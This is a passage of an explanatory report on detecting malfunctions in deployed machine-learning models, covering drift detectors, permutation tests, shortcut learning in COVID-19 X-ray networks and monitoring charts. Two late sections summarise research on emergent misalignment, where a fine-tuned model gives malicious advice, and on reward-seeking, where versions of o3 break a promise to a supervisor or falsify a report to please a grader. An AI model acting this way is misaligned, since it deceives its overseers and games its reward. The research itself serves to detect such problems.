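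To check 20 new patients, the software first computes the normal answer for each one. It then draws many alternative sets of 20 answers, counts how many answers in each set differ from the normal ones, and keeps the highest count. Taking the highest count imitates the Detectron's search for the model that disagrees most. Suppose the highest count is nine. The software has already done the same calculation for many random samples of familiar patients, and it raises an alarm if nine is higher than the count for, say, 95% of those samples.

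This takes little computing power, so it could run on a small device at the bedside. But the hospital has to train the model with this kind of last layer from the start. The alternatives also differ only in the last layer, so they tend to agree with the normal prediction. D3M therefore adds randomness to the answers, and engineers have to choose how much. With too much randomness, the method can catch every harmful change but also raise an alarm about everything else.

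D3M also fails to raise an alarm when the last layer is confident about a wrong answer, because the layer's curves are then narrow and nearly all the alternatives agree with that answer. The Detectron can still catch such an error if the training data are also consistent with a different answer.

### D3M on hospital records

The researchers tested D3M on records from general medical wards, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. In one test, they trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to records from each half-year that followed. The data changed over time but the model's performance hardly did, so any alarm would have been false. D3M raised fewer false alarms than the rival methods, at a rate near the intended 5%.

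In the other test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with a growing share of patients outside that age range. Performance clearly fell, and both D3M and the rival methods detected this. The test was still necessary because a detector that never raised an alarm would have passed the first test perfectly.

The results on smaller samples were much less steady. With 50 heart patients, D3M caught an average of 69% of the changes over ten runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points. With 20 patients it caught 25%, less than the 38% it caught with 10 patients, although more data should make detection easier. The researchers acknowledge this noise and say D3M needs more careful tuning than competing methods. A hospital that sets it up only once might get a good detector or a poor one.

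On the tissue images, D3M was steadier and caught 89% of the changes with ten images and 99% with 50. Comparing these figures with the Detectron's similar ones is not quite fair, because the researchers allowed D3M a false alarm rate of 10% in these tests, while the Detectron's figures are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%.

### Checking a single output in reverse

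The Detectron and D3M each give one result for a whole batch of inputs. A radiologist may instead want to know whether the outline of a kidney on today's scan is right. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this that reverses the usual test.

The deployed model outlines the kidney on the new scan. The engineers treat this outline as if it were correct and use it to train a small model on that one scan. They then run the small model on a set of reference scans in which experts have already outlined the kidney, and calculate the Dice score for each one. The highest of these scores is the estimate of how good the original outline is:

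estimated quality = max over k of Dice(F(Jₖ), Sₖ)

Here F is the small model, Jₖ is a reference scan and Sₖ is the experts' outline of the kidney on it. If the deployed model outlined the kidney well, the small model has learned to recognize a kidney and should find it on at least one similar reference scan. If the deployed model outlined part of the liver instead, the small model has learned to recognize liver and will score badly on every reference scan.

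The method uses the highest score because a model trained on one scan can't be expected to work on patients who look very different. Suppose the scores on five reference scans are 0.35, 0.52, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.88. The original outline is probably good, because a score of 0.88 would be hard to reach by accident. The average, 0.62, would suggest a mediocre outline.

The method can also catch some errors that output rules miss, such as a boundary that is a few millimetres too far out all the way round. The small model should learn to draw its boundaries too far out as well, so they won't match the experts' outlines.

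### Results on 35 volunteers

Valindria and colleagues tested the method on whole-body scans of 35 healthy volunteers, in which experts had outlined 15 organs and bones. They used three models to produce the outlines to be checked, and tried three kinds of small model for checking them.

The best kind, called a single atlas, uses software to stretch and bend the new scan until it lines up with a reference scan, carrying the outline along with it. This involves no training in the ordinary sense. The estimated Dice scores had a correlation of 0.955 to 0.973 with the true scores, depending on which model had produced the outlines, and were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. Small neural networks did much worse, with correlations below 0.78 and average errors above 0.2, probably because they can't learn enough from one scan.

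The highest correlation, 0.973, is partly due to missing outlines. One of the three models often produced no outline of the adrenal glands. A missing outline has a true score of zero, and the method automatically estimates zero because the small model has nothing to learn from. Without these cases, that model's correlation fell to 0.892.

The researchers also deliberately weakened one of the models to test whether the method would detect bad outlines of large organs. It detected them for every organ except the bladder. On one of the types of scan they used, the bladder is much brighter than its surroundings, so even a bad outline may contain enough bright pixels to train the small model to find the bladder correctly on a reference scan. A high score means that the outline was good enough to train the small model, and for an organ that is easy to recognise, even a poor outline may be enough.

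The method was also poor at estimating how far an outline's boundary was from the true one. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.19 with the actual values for the largest distance between the two boundaries and 0.02 for the average distance. These distances can matter more than overlap, such as when a surgeon or radiotherapist needs to avoid a nearby organ. But the researchers tested this with a different kind of small model, not with the single atlas.

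### Heart scans from the UK Biobank

In *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019) applied the single-atlas version to heart scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They stretched each of 100 reference scans to fit the new scan, instead of the reverse, to avoid distorting the outline they were checking.

Experts had outlined 4,805 scans by hand. A model produced automatic outlines of varying quality for the same scans, and those with a Dice score below 0.7 counted as poor. The method sorted 95% of the automatic outlines correctly, but a check that passed every outline would have been right 88% of the time, because most were good. The method caught 443 of the 589 poor outlines (75%) and wrongly flagged 77 of the 4,216 good ones.

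Measuring the average distance between boundaries worked better here. The researchers counted an outline as poor if this distance was more than 2 millimetres, and the method caught 2,429 of 2,497 poor outlines (97%). The earlier failure on distances may therefore have been due to the kind of small model or the variety of organs rather than the method as a whole. The difference was especially large for the muscular wall of the left side of the heart, where the method sorted only 45% of outlines correctly by Dice score but 97% by distance. A small shift in the outline of a thin structure greatly reduces the overlap but hardly changes the distance.

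The researchers then ran the method on 7,250 more scans that had no expert outlines. An expert had looked at three layers of each scan and scored the outline out of six. The method's estimates broadly agreed with these scores. In one case, the expert had given five out of six to an outline that was clearly wrong, while the method had rated it as poor, so a quick human inspection is an imperfect standard for judging an automatic one.

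Checking each scan took 11 minutes on an eight-core computer. That is fast enough for a study that processes scans overnight, but too slow for staff to decide whether to repeat a scan while the patient is still in the machine.

### Faster versions with in-context models

An in-context model can do a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) uses two such models in place of the small model: UniverSeg, built for medical images, and SAM 2, a general model for images and video. One of these models receives the new scan and the outline to be checked as its example, then outlines the same structure on the reference images.

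The tests covered ten collections of medical images. For each new image, the software picked the eight most similar reference images. UniverSeg took 0.37 seconds per image and SAM 2 took 0.70 seconds, compared with about a minute for the single atlas. The estimates were about as good as before, and sometimes better. On microscope images of cells, the single atlas failed completely because cells have no fixed arrangement that software could line up. SAM 2's estimates had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true scores.

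Cosarinsky and colleagues also replaced the single estimate with a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time. The software takes the 30th and 90th percentiles of the scores on the reference images, then widens this range at each end by a margin it calculated from other images with known outlines. For example, if the percentiles are 0.70 and 0.86 and the margin is 0.04, the range is 0.66 to 0.90.

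The ranges frequently contained the true score less often than intended. With SAM 2, the share was between 82% and 95%, depending on the collection. The guarantee holds only if the images used to set the margin come from the same source as the new ones. When the researchers made sure of this, the share reached 90%. A hospital would most want the guarantee just after buying a different scanner, but can't count on it then.

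Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data*, used UniverSeg to estimate the average quality of a group of outlines. A group average is useful for detecting malfunctions because they usually affect many cases. The researchers saved 20 versions of a model at different points in its training, from poor to good, and measured the true score and the reverse score of each. They fitted a straight line to estimate the true score from the reverse score. On images set aside from six collections, the estimated Dice scores were off by 0.025 on average, and their correlation with the true scores was 0.956.

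Those images came from the same collections as the ones used to fit the line, so the test doesn't show whether the line would still be right with a different scanner or different patients. The collections include skin cancers, although Zou and colleagues consider the original method unsuitable for tumours and other lesions because their shape and position vary so much.

### Why concept drift stays hidden

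None of these methods can detect pure concept drift. When the hospital stops prescribing the drug that harmed older patients' kidneys, those patients' risk halves, but their records look the same as before. The deployed model, its copies and its random variants all give the same answers as last year. Ginsberg and colleagues state the general rule that, without ground truth, a test can identify only covariate shift.

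A test without ground truth uses only the inputs x and the outputs that various models return for them. Pure concept drift doesn't change the input distribution P(x), so the test's results have the same distribution before and after the drift. If the test raises a false alarm in 5% of checks on a healthy model, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of checks after the drift. This detection rate is no better than chance, and a larger drift or more patients won't improve it.

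Concept drift often accompanies a change in the inputs, as it did with COVID-19. A test may then raise an alarm because the inputs changed, but it can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the concept drift. It may also stop raising alarms once engineers have updated the model to handle the new mix of patients.

A comparison model doesn't solve the problem unless it has learned from recent outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on models that make risk decisions, notes that if both models learned from the same biased data, concept drift affects them equally and they keep agreeing. Training a new comparison model can also take weeks or months.

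Reverse classification accuracy uses ground truth from the past. A kidney's boundary doesn't change, so old reference scans usually remain valid. But if doctors decide to outline the spinal canal instead of the spinal cord, a model that still outlines the cord will match the old references and get a high score, even though doctors no longer want those outlines.

### Using a few correct answers

Since some correct answers are necessary, it makes sense to collect them where they are most informative. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers a company checking whether a new model is worse than the one it would replace. As in McNemar's test, cases that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison, so the company needs correct answers only where the models disagree. In realistic updates, the two models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases.

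Suppose the hospital's deployed model and a comparison model disagree on 80 of 1,000 patients. The staff need to find out what happened to only those 80. If the comparison model was right about 50 of them and the deployed model about 30, the comparison model's error rate is two percentage points lower, the same difference the staff would find by looking up all 1,000. The method also lets the staff check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is sufficient, without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion.

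But both models may be wrong about many of the other 920 patients. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested ways of finding such cases with probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal state of a larger model. When a detector was trained on correct answers for the same kind of data, its AUROC for finding shared errors was 0.73 with one type of probe and 0.82 with the other. When the correct answers came from other datasets, these fell to 0.66 and 0.64. With the first type of probe, a score that used no correct answers reached 0.77, higher than both detectors. If the same is true of patients, another hospital's outcomes would help little in finding the two models' shared errors. The staff would do better to look up the outcomes of a random sample of their own 920 patients.

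## Retraining on deliberately altered data to find the cause

A disagreement between the deployed model and a comparison model trained on newer or outside data can reveal a malfunction, but it seldom shows the cause, because the two models differ in many ways at once. To find the cause, engineers can change one property of the training data, retrain the model with everything else the same, and check whether the suspect behaviour persists.

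Suppose the model that detects collapsed lungs catches 95% of cases in patients who already have a chest tube, but only 60% in patients who don't. The engineers suspect it relies on the tube, so they edit the tubes out of the training images and retrain. If the new model catches about 80% of cases in both groups, the tubes probably caused the gap. If the gap stays at 35 points, something else must explain it. For instance, doctors may treat the largest collapses first, which would leave the cases that are hardest to detect among untreated patients.

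The engineers should also retrain on the unaltered images. If that model has no gap either, editing out the tubes can't have closed it. They need several runs on each set of images, because random variation between runs could shift the gap by a few points.

### Scrambled labels

The most drastic alteration is to shuffle the labels, or recorded outcomes, so that each patient gets the outcome of another patient chosen at random. The data still contain the same patients and the same number of injuries, but nothing in a patient's record can predict the label any more. A model trained on these data should do no better than guessing on patients held out of training.

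Suppose the invented hospital has a separate kidney model for transplant patients. It learned from only 120 people, 24 of whom developed an injury, and doctors complain that its scores look random. Its held-out AUROC is 0.64, which could be luck with so few patients. The engineers shuffle the 120 labels, repeat the whole training and testing procedure, and record the new AUROC. They do this 99 times, then calculate the permutation p-value:

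p = (r + 1) / (k + 1)

Here k is the number of shuffles and r is the number of shuffled runs that scored at least as high as the real one. If three of the 99 runs reached 0.64, p is 4/100. A model that had learned nothing would score this high about 4% of the time, so the real model has probably learned something, though not much.

The formula adds one to each number because the real arrangement of the labels is one of the possible arrangements. Otherwise, if no shuffled run matched the real score, the p-value would be zero, implying that chance could never produce the result. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages make this mistake, and that most published values are too low by about 1/k. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1%.

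Shuffling can also expose a faulty test. The 99 scores from shuffled labels should average about 0.5. If they average 0.62, the models are predicting random labels, so information about the test patients' labels must have leaked into training. This happens if engineers use all 120 patients to pick the ten most predictive of 500 blood measurements, and only then set some patients aside for testing. To catch the leak, they have to shuffle the labels before picking the measurements.

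A low p-value doesn't show that the model learned the right thing. The chest-tube model would pass easily, because tubes accompany collapsed lungs in its data. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes a second test, which checks whether the model benefits from using measurements in combination. It shuffles each input separately among patients with the same outcome, so an injured patient might get one injured patient's creatinine and another's urine output. Each measurement still predicts the outcome as well as before, but the shuffling breaks the links between measurements within each outcome group. If the retrained model scores just as well, combinations were not contributing to the original model's score.

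### Memorised labels and misleading explanations

Accuracy on the training data cannot replace accuracy on held-out data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained image networks on shuffled labels until their predictions matched those labels for more than 95% of the training images. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing, because they had memorised a random label for each training image. High training accuracy on shuffled labels is therefore not a sign of a leak, and high training accuracy on real labels does not show that a model has learned anything useful.

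The researchers used these networks to test saliency maps, heat maps that highlight the pixels a network supposedly relied on. An engineer might use one to check whether a model relies on the lung or the tube. In the data randomisation test, they made maps of the same images for a network trained on real labels and one trained on shuffled labels. The second network had learned no real connection between images and answers, so a faithful method should produce clearly different maps for the two networks.

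Some methods passed the test. Gradient maps, which show how much the network's score changes when a pixel changes slightly, differed substantially between the network trained on true labels and the one trained on shuffled labels. So did maps from a method called GradCAM. But with Guided BackProp, the map for the network trained on shuffled labels still covered most of a handwritten digit, and a person could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

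Adebayo and colleagues also replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroyed what the network had learned, but the Guided BackProp maps did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. An engineer who saw a lung outlined in such a map might wrongly conclude that the model had examined the lung.

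*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this verdict, finding that the results of the random-parameter test depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the answer, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. A method that fails on one kind of image may work on another. Researchers still use the original test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

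### Blacking out the lungs

Removing only the relevant part of the input gives a more specific result than scrambling every label. In early 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. They had few COVID-19 images, mostly from one public repository, so they took images of other patients from older collections. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a network that reached 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images from the repository and 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays. The network could have reached that accuracy by distinguishing adults from children.

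Maguolo and Nanni scaled each image so its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a 300-pixel square in the middle, which hid most of the lungs. They retrained AlexNet, an older image network, to recognise which of four collections an image came from. It distinguished the COVID-19 repository from each of the other three with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. If all the COVID-19 images in a study come from that repository, a network can appear to detect the disease very well without using the lungs.

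In a second experiment, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the lungs blacked out. This time they left one of the older collections out of training and used it for testing. The AUROC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for the two collections made up mostly of adults, and to 0.36, worse than guessing, for the collection of children's images. The network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that it had learned what the older collections looked like and labelled anything unfamiliar as COVID-19.

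Some tests don't need images. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* combined X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's average rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both systems scored 0.931 on the same test, which is much less impressive given that baseline.

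The reverse experiment is to train a network to detect a single suspected shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this for image contrast and sharpness. The networks could tell COVID-19 images from others in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. For those three datasets, this rules out only the shortcuts that the networks could detect.

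### From a possible shortcut to an actual one

The blacked-out images prove that a network can get a high score without the lungs, but a network trained on whole images might use both the lungs and the edges of the picture. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks use. They left the lungs in the images and rebuilt networks of the kind that other researchers had published.

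The researchers trained one set of networks on COVID-19 images from the public repository and other images from a US hospital. The AUROC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The researchers describe the first drop as a loss of half the performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

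Besides shortcuts, a difference in labels could also have caused the performance gap. Many images in the public repository came from scientific articles, which tend to publish X-rays with clear signs of disease. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive and still have a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore changed the Spanish labels so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, then retrained the model. The AUROC on the first dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, so the difference in labels could explain little of the gap.

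They then tested how a trained network responded to edited images. X-rays often carry a small letter marking the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the estimate more than the marker swap did, which gives a p-value of 5/1,001, or about 0.5%, by the same formula as for shuffled labels. The estimate for the patient with COVID-19 fell only to about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature that mattered.

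DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score at an outside hospital does not prove that a model is sound. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, the shortcut will work in both. Part of the 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts.

### Matched data sets for language models

A company can look for the cause of a language model's behavior by training it on datasets that differ in one respect. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Emergent Misalignment* to study an unexpected side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The resulting model also misbehaved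 on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave answers such as malicious advice or praise for AI enslaving humans about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on control datasets to find out which property of the data was responsible. One dataset contained secure code, and the model trained on it did not misbehave, which ruled out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. Another contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model hardly misbehaved either. The misbehavior therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to a user who had not asked for it and did not know it was insecure.

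A third comparison, with a model trained to accept harmful requests, ruled out the explanation that training on insecure code had simply removed the model's safeguards. The two models behaved differently. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this difference, noting that a model can still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving worse on open-ended questions.

The same paper describes later experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports also produced broad misbehaviour in several families of models. An engineer who saw this misbehaviour and looked only for insecure code could miss the cause.

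The training data only partly explain a model's misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misbehaviour varies from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions would produce it afterwards. The same dataset could therefore affect another company's model differently.

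### Opposed beliefs about the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same either way, so an ordinary known-answer test can't detect the problem.

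Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model follows the grader or its users. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and for the other copy these preferences were reversed. If the model tends to follow the grader, each copy should write code in the style it learned that the grader rewards.

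Let f be one of the two styles, G the grader and D the users or developers. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D does not − rate of f when D prefers f and G does not

The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users' preferences. If they only described a grader that favors a certain style, a model trying to please users might infer that users favor it too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar mistake in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a style of code, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

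The researchers chose fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve an odd statement in its instructions or recognise it as a test. They first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already tended to.

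They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the job and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the job finished.

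| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what the documents said the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in neutral style choices also grew during training when the grader was one of the two sides, but changed little otherwise. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better. However, all the versions came from a single training run, and the figures don't describe OpenAI's released o3, which also had safety training.

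### Artefacts of the alteration

Altering the data can give the model a new clue. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out a square of fixed size in each image, then resized every image to a square. This would make the black area in a tall image wider than it was high, which could reveal the shape of the original and so its source. They repeated the experiment with images trimmed to similar proportions and with more even contrast. The AUROC for recognising the COVID-19 repository was still 0.92 to 0.97, so the shape of the blacked-out area was not the main clue.

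The documents in the o3 experiment also had a side effect. The early version broke its promise more often than either of its fine-tuned copies. The researchers suspect that reading about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of the grader's supposed preferences. If they had compared only one copy with the original, they would have mistaken this for an effect of those preferences. Comparing two copies with equally large alterations removes much of the problem. For the chest-tube model, the engineers could retrain on images with an equally large patch edited out of another part of each image as a control.

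### The retrained model is not the deployed one

A retraining experiment tests a method of making models, and the deployed model is only one of the models that method can produce. DeGrave and colleagues had to rebuild the COVID-19 networks because researchers had published instructions for making them instead of the trained networks. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave says that the same instructions can produce a range of models because of retraining noise. The team therefore made and tested hundreds. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where they worked, at least one of the published models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients.

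Once retraining points to a cause, engineers can check the deployed model for it. If models trained on images without chest tubes do not have the gap, they can run the consistency test on the deployed model, using images with the tubes edited out. This test requires no retraining.

Fine-tuned copies raise the same problem. Højmark and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning documents changed only what the model had learned about the grader and the other parties, but they did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. They also needed many attempts to get the method working, so if they found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they could not tell whether the model was sound or the documents had failed to take effect.

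### Several causes for one symptom

Removing one cause may change nothing if another can produce the same behaviour. Suppose X-rays of treated patients contain both a chest tube and a typed label from the intensive-care unit. The original model identifies 95% of collapsed lungs in held-out images from the same archive, and the engineers retrain it three times:

| Removed from the training and test images | Collapsed lungs identified |
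|---|---|
| Tube | 94% |
| Typed label | 94% |
| Both | 78% |

If the engineers had removed only one shortcut at a time, they would have concluded that neither mattered. The last run, with both removed, shows that the model needs at least one of them to reach its usual score. The number of runs needed to test every combination doubles with each suspected shortcut, so five shortcuts require 32 runs. Engineers can instead start by removing all five and then restore them one at a time, although they may still miss a shortcut that nobody suspected.

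### The cost of retraining

For a small model that uses patient records, 99 shuffled runs might take an afternoon. Each COVID-19 network took DeGrave and colleagues about five hours to train on one graphics processor, so 99 runs would take almost three weeks. If engineers had time for only 19 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value would be 5%.

Almost no one has the resources to train a large language model from scratch for each suspected cause. Even the experiments on coding style in o3 required 36 fine-tuned models for each of the four saved versions, or 144 in all. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than full training, but it only shows the effect of adding data to an existing model. If a malfunction comes from the original training data, adding documents can show that similar data would be enough to cause it, but not that the original data did.

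## How often the checks raise false alarms or miss failures

Retraining a model to find the cause of an alarm can take weeks, so a team first needs some idea of whether the alarm is real. A check's false alarm rate is the share of its runs on a healthy model that raise an alarm, and its detection power is the share of real malfunctions it catches. The share of alarms that are real depends on both of these and on how common malfunctions are.

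Suppose 200 hospitals use the kidney model for about a year, or 10,000 weeks in all, and it malfunctions in 1% of those weeks. Each hospital runs a weekly check with a power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy model | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. If π is the share of weeks with a malfunction, β the power and α the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

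share of alarms that are real = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

An alarm therefore justifies a closer look, but probably not switching the model off. A second check with the same rates, run only after an alarm, would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be real. It would also miss nine malfunctions that the first check caught. This works only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. Rerunning the same check on the same data would mostly confirm the same false alarms.

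A week without an alarm is reassuring only if the power is high. Here, a malfunction goes undetected in about 0.1% of the weeks without an alarm. With a power of 20%, the figure would be 0.8%, only slightly below the 1% the hospitals started with. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the power to detect the smallest change that matters in practice, and treating the absence of an alarm as uninformative if that power is below 80%.

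### Testing every day

If a hospital runs a test every day with a false alarm rate of 5%, and each day's result is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79% over 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰) and nearly 100% over a year.

Repeated tests can be much less likely to raise at least one false alarm when they share data than when they are independent. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*. In each simulation, they generated 100 random numbers with a true average of zero. From the 20th number on, they tested after each new number whether the average of all the numbers so far differed from zero. At least one of these 81 tests raised a false alarm in 23% of the simulations, compared with the 98% they calculated for 81 independent tests. The false alarms came in clusters,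 because one new number hardly changes an average that is already too high or too low by chance.

A poorly chosen threshold can be worse still. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. One detector, the population stability index, is common in credit scoring. It sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share with its original share. With the usual threshold of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, because each of the ten bins held only about five cases and chance alone changed the shares a lot. With 200 cases a day, it raised an alarm on fewer than two days on average. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms, but it also detected almost none of the shifts that Singh inserted, even when they added 20 years to people's ages.

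The simplest way to limit false alarms over repeated tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in 30 tests, each test gets a rate of 0.17%. But this makes each test more likely to miss a real failure. A test on 200 new patients detects a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% about 70% of the time at the 5% rate, but less than a third of the time at 0.17%. The average wait for an alarm rises from about one and a half tests to three or four. The hospital also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run, which is awkward for a model that may stay in use for years.

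Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms for three of the detectors. However, the detailed counts are identical with and without the correction, so the experiment doesn't support that conclusion.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A model that gets slightly worse may never produce one result bad enough to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small shortfalls instead. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used one to monitor models that read mammograms. For a fall in performance, the calculation is equivalent to:

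Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + (μ − mᵢ) − k)

Here mᵢ is the latest result, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Teams often set k to half the fall they want to detect quickly.

Suppose the kidney model's weekly accuracy averages 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the hospital sets k at 1 point and h at 10. The model gets worse, and the next nine results are 88, 87, 90, 87, 88, 86, 89, 87 and 88%. The sum goes 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 8, 8, 10, 11, and the alarm goes off in the ninth week, when the sum passes 10. A chart that looks at each result separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would raise no alarm in those nine weeks because no result is below 84%.

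The statistics-software maker JMP gives the average number of results before an alarm for both kinds of chart, with the same k and h in standard deviations as in this example:

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Chart of single results | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative-sum chart detects small changes much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly. A team can run both charts, but together they will raise more false alarms than either would alone.

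A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a chart of this kind on clinical risk models by inserting 48 shifts across three patient cohorts. At a threshold of six standard deviations, the chart caught 40 of the shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight misses came from another, so the right threshold may differ from place to place. The average delay leaves out the missed shifts, so a chart with a high threshold can seem faster than it is.

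### Tests that stay valid however long they run

A cumulative-sum chart can make false alarms rare, but it will raise one if it runs long enough. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a stronger guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a healthy model. Tests with this guarantee work like bets that something has changed.

Suppose the healthy kidney model is wrong about 10% of patients. The gambler starts with one dollar. Each time a patient's outcome becomes known, the gambler's money doubles if the model was wrong and shrinks to 8/9 of its value if the model was right. While the model is healthy, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The alarm goes off if the gambler ever reaches $20. If more than 5% of gamblers betting against healthy models reached $20 and stopped there, their average wealth would be more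 than a dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs.

If the model's error rate rises to 20% on the first day, the gambler reaches $20 after about 70 patients. But if the model works normally for the first 1,000 patients, the gambler loses nearly everything and needs about 900 patients after the change to win it back. Splitting the dollar among gamblers who start at different times shortens this delay. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives the gambler who starts with patient t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). The gambler who starts just after the change has about a millionth of a dollar but no losses to recover, and reaches $20 after about 380 patients.

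Liu and colleagues proved that with such a guarantee, this delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the healthy period's length. Their method comes close to this limit, and it detected shifts after long healthy periods two to five times faster than earlier methods of the same type. It also works on scores that can be computed without knowing the correct answers, such as the model's confidence.

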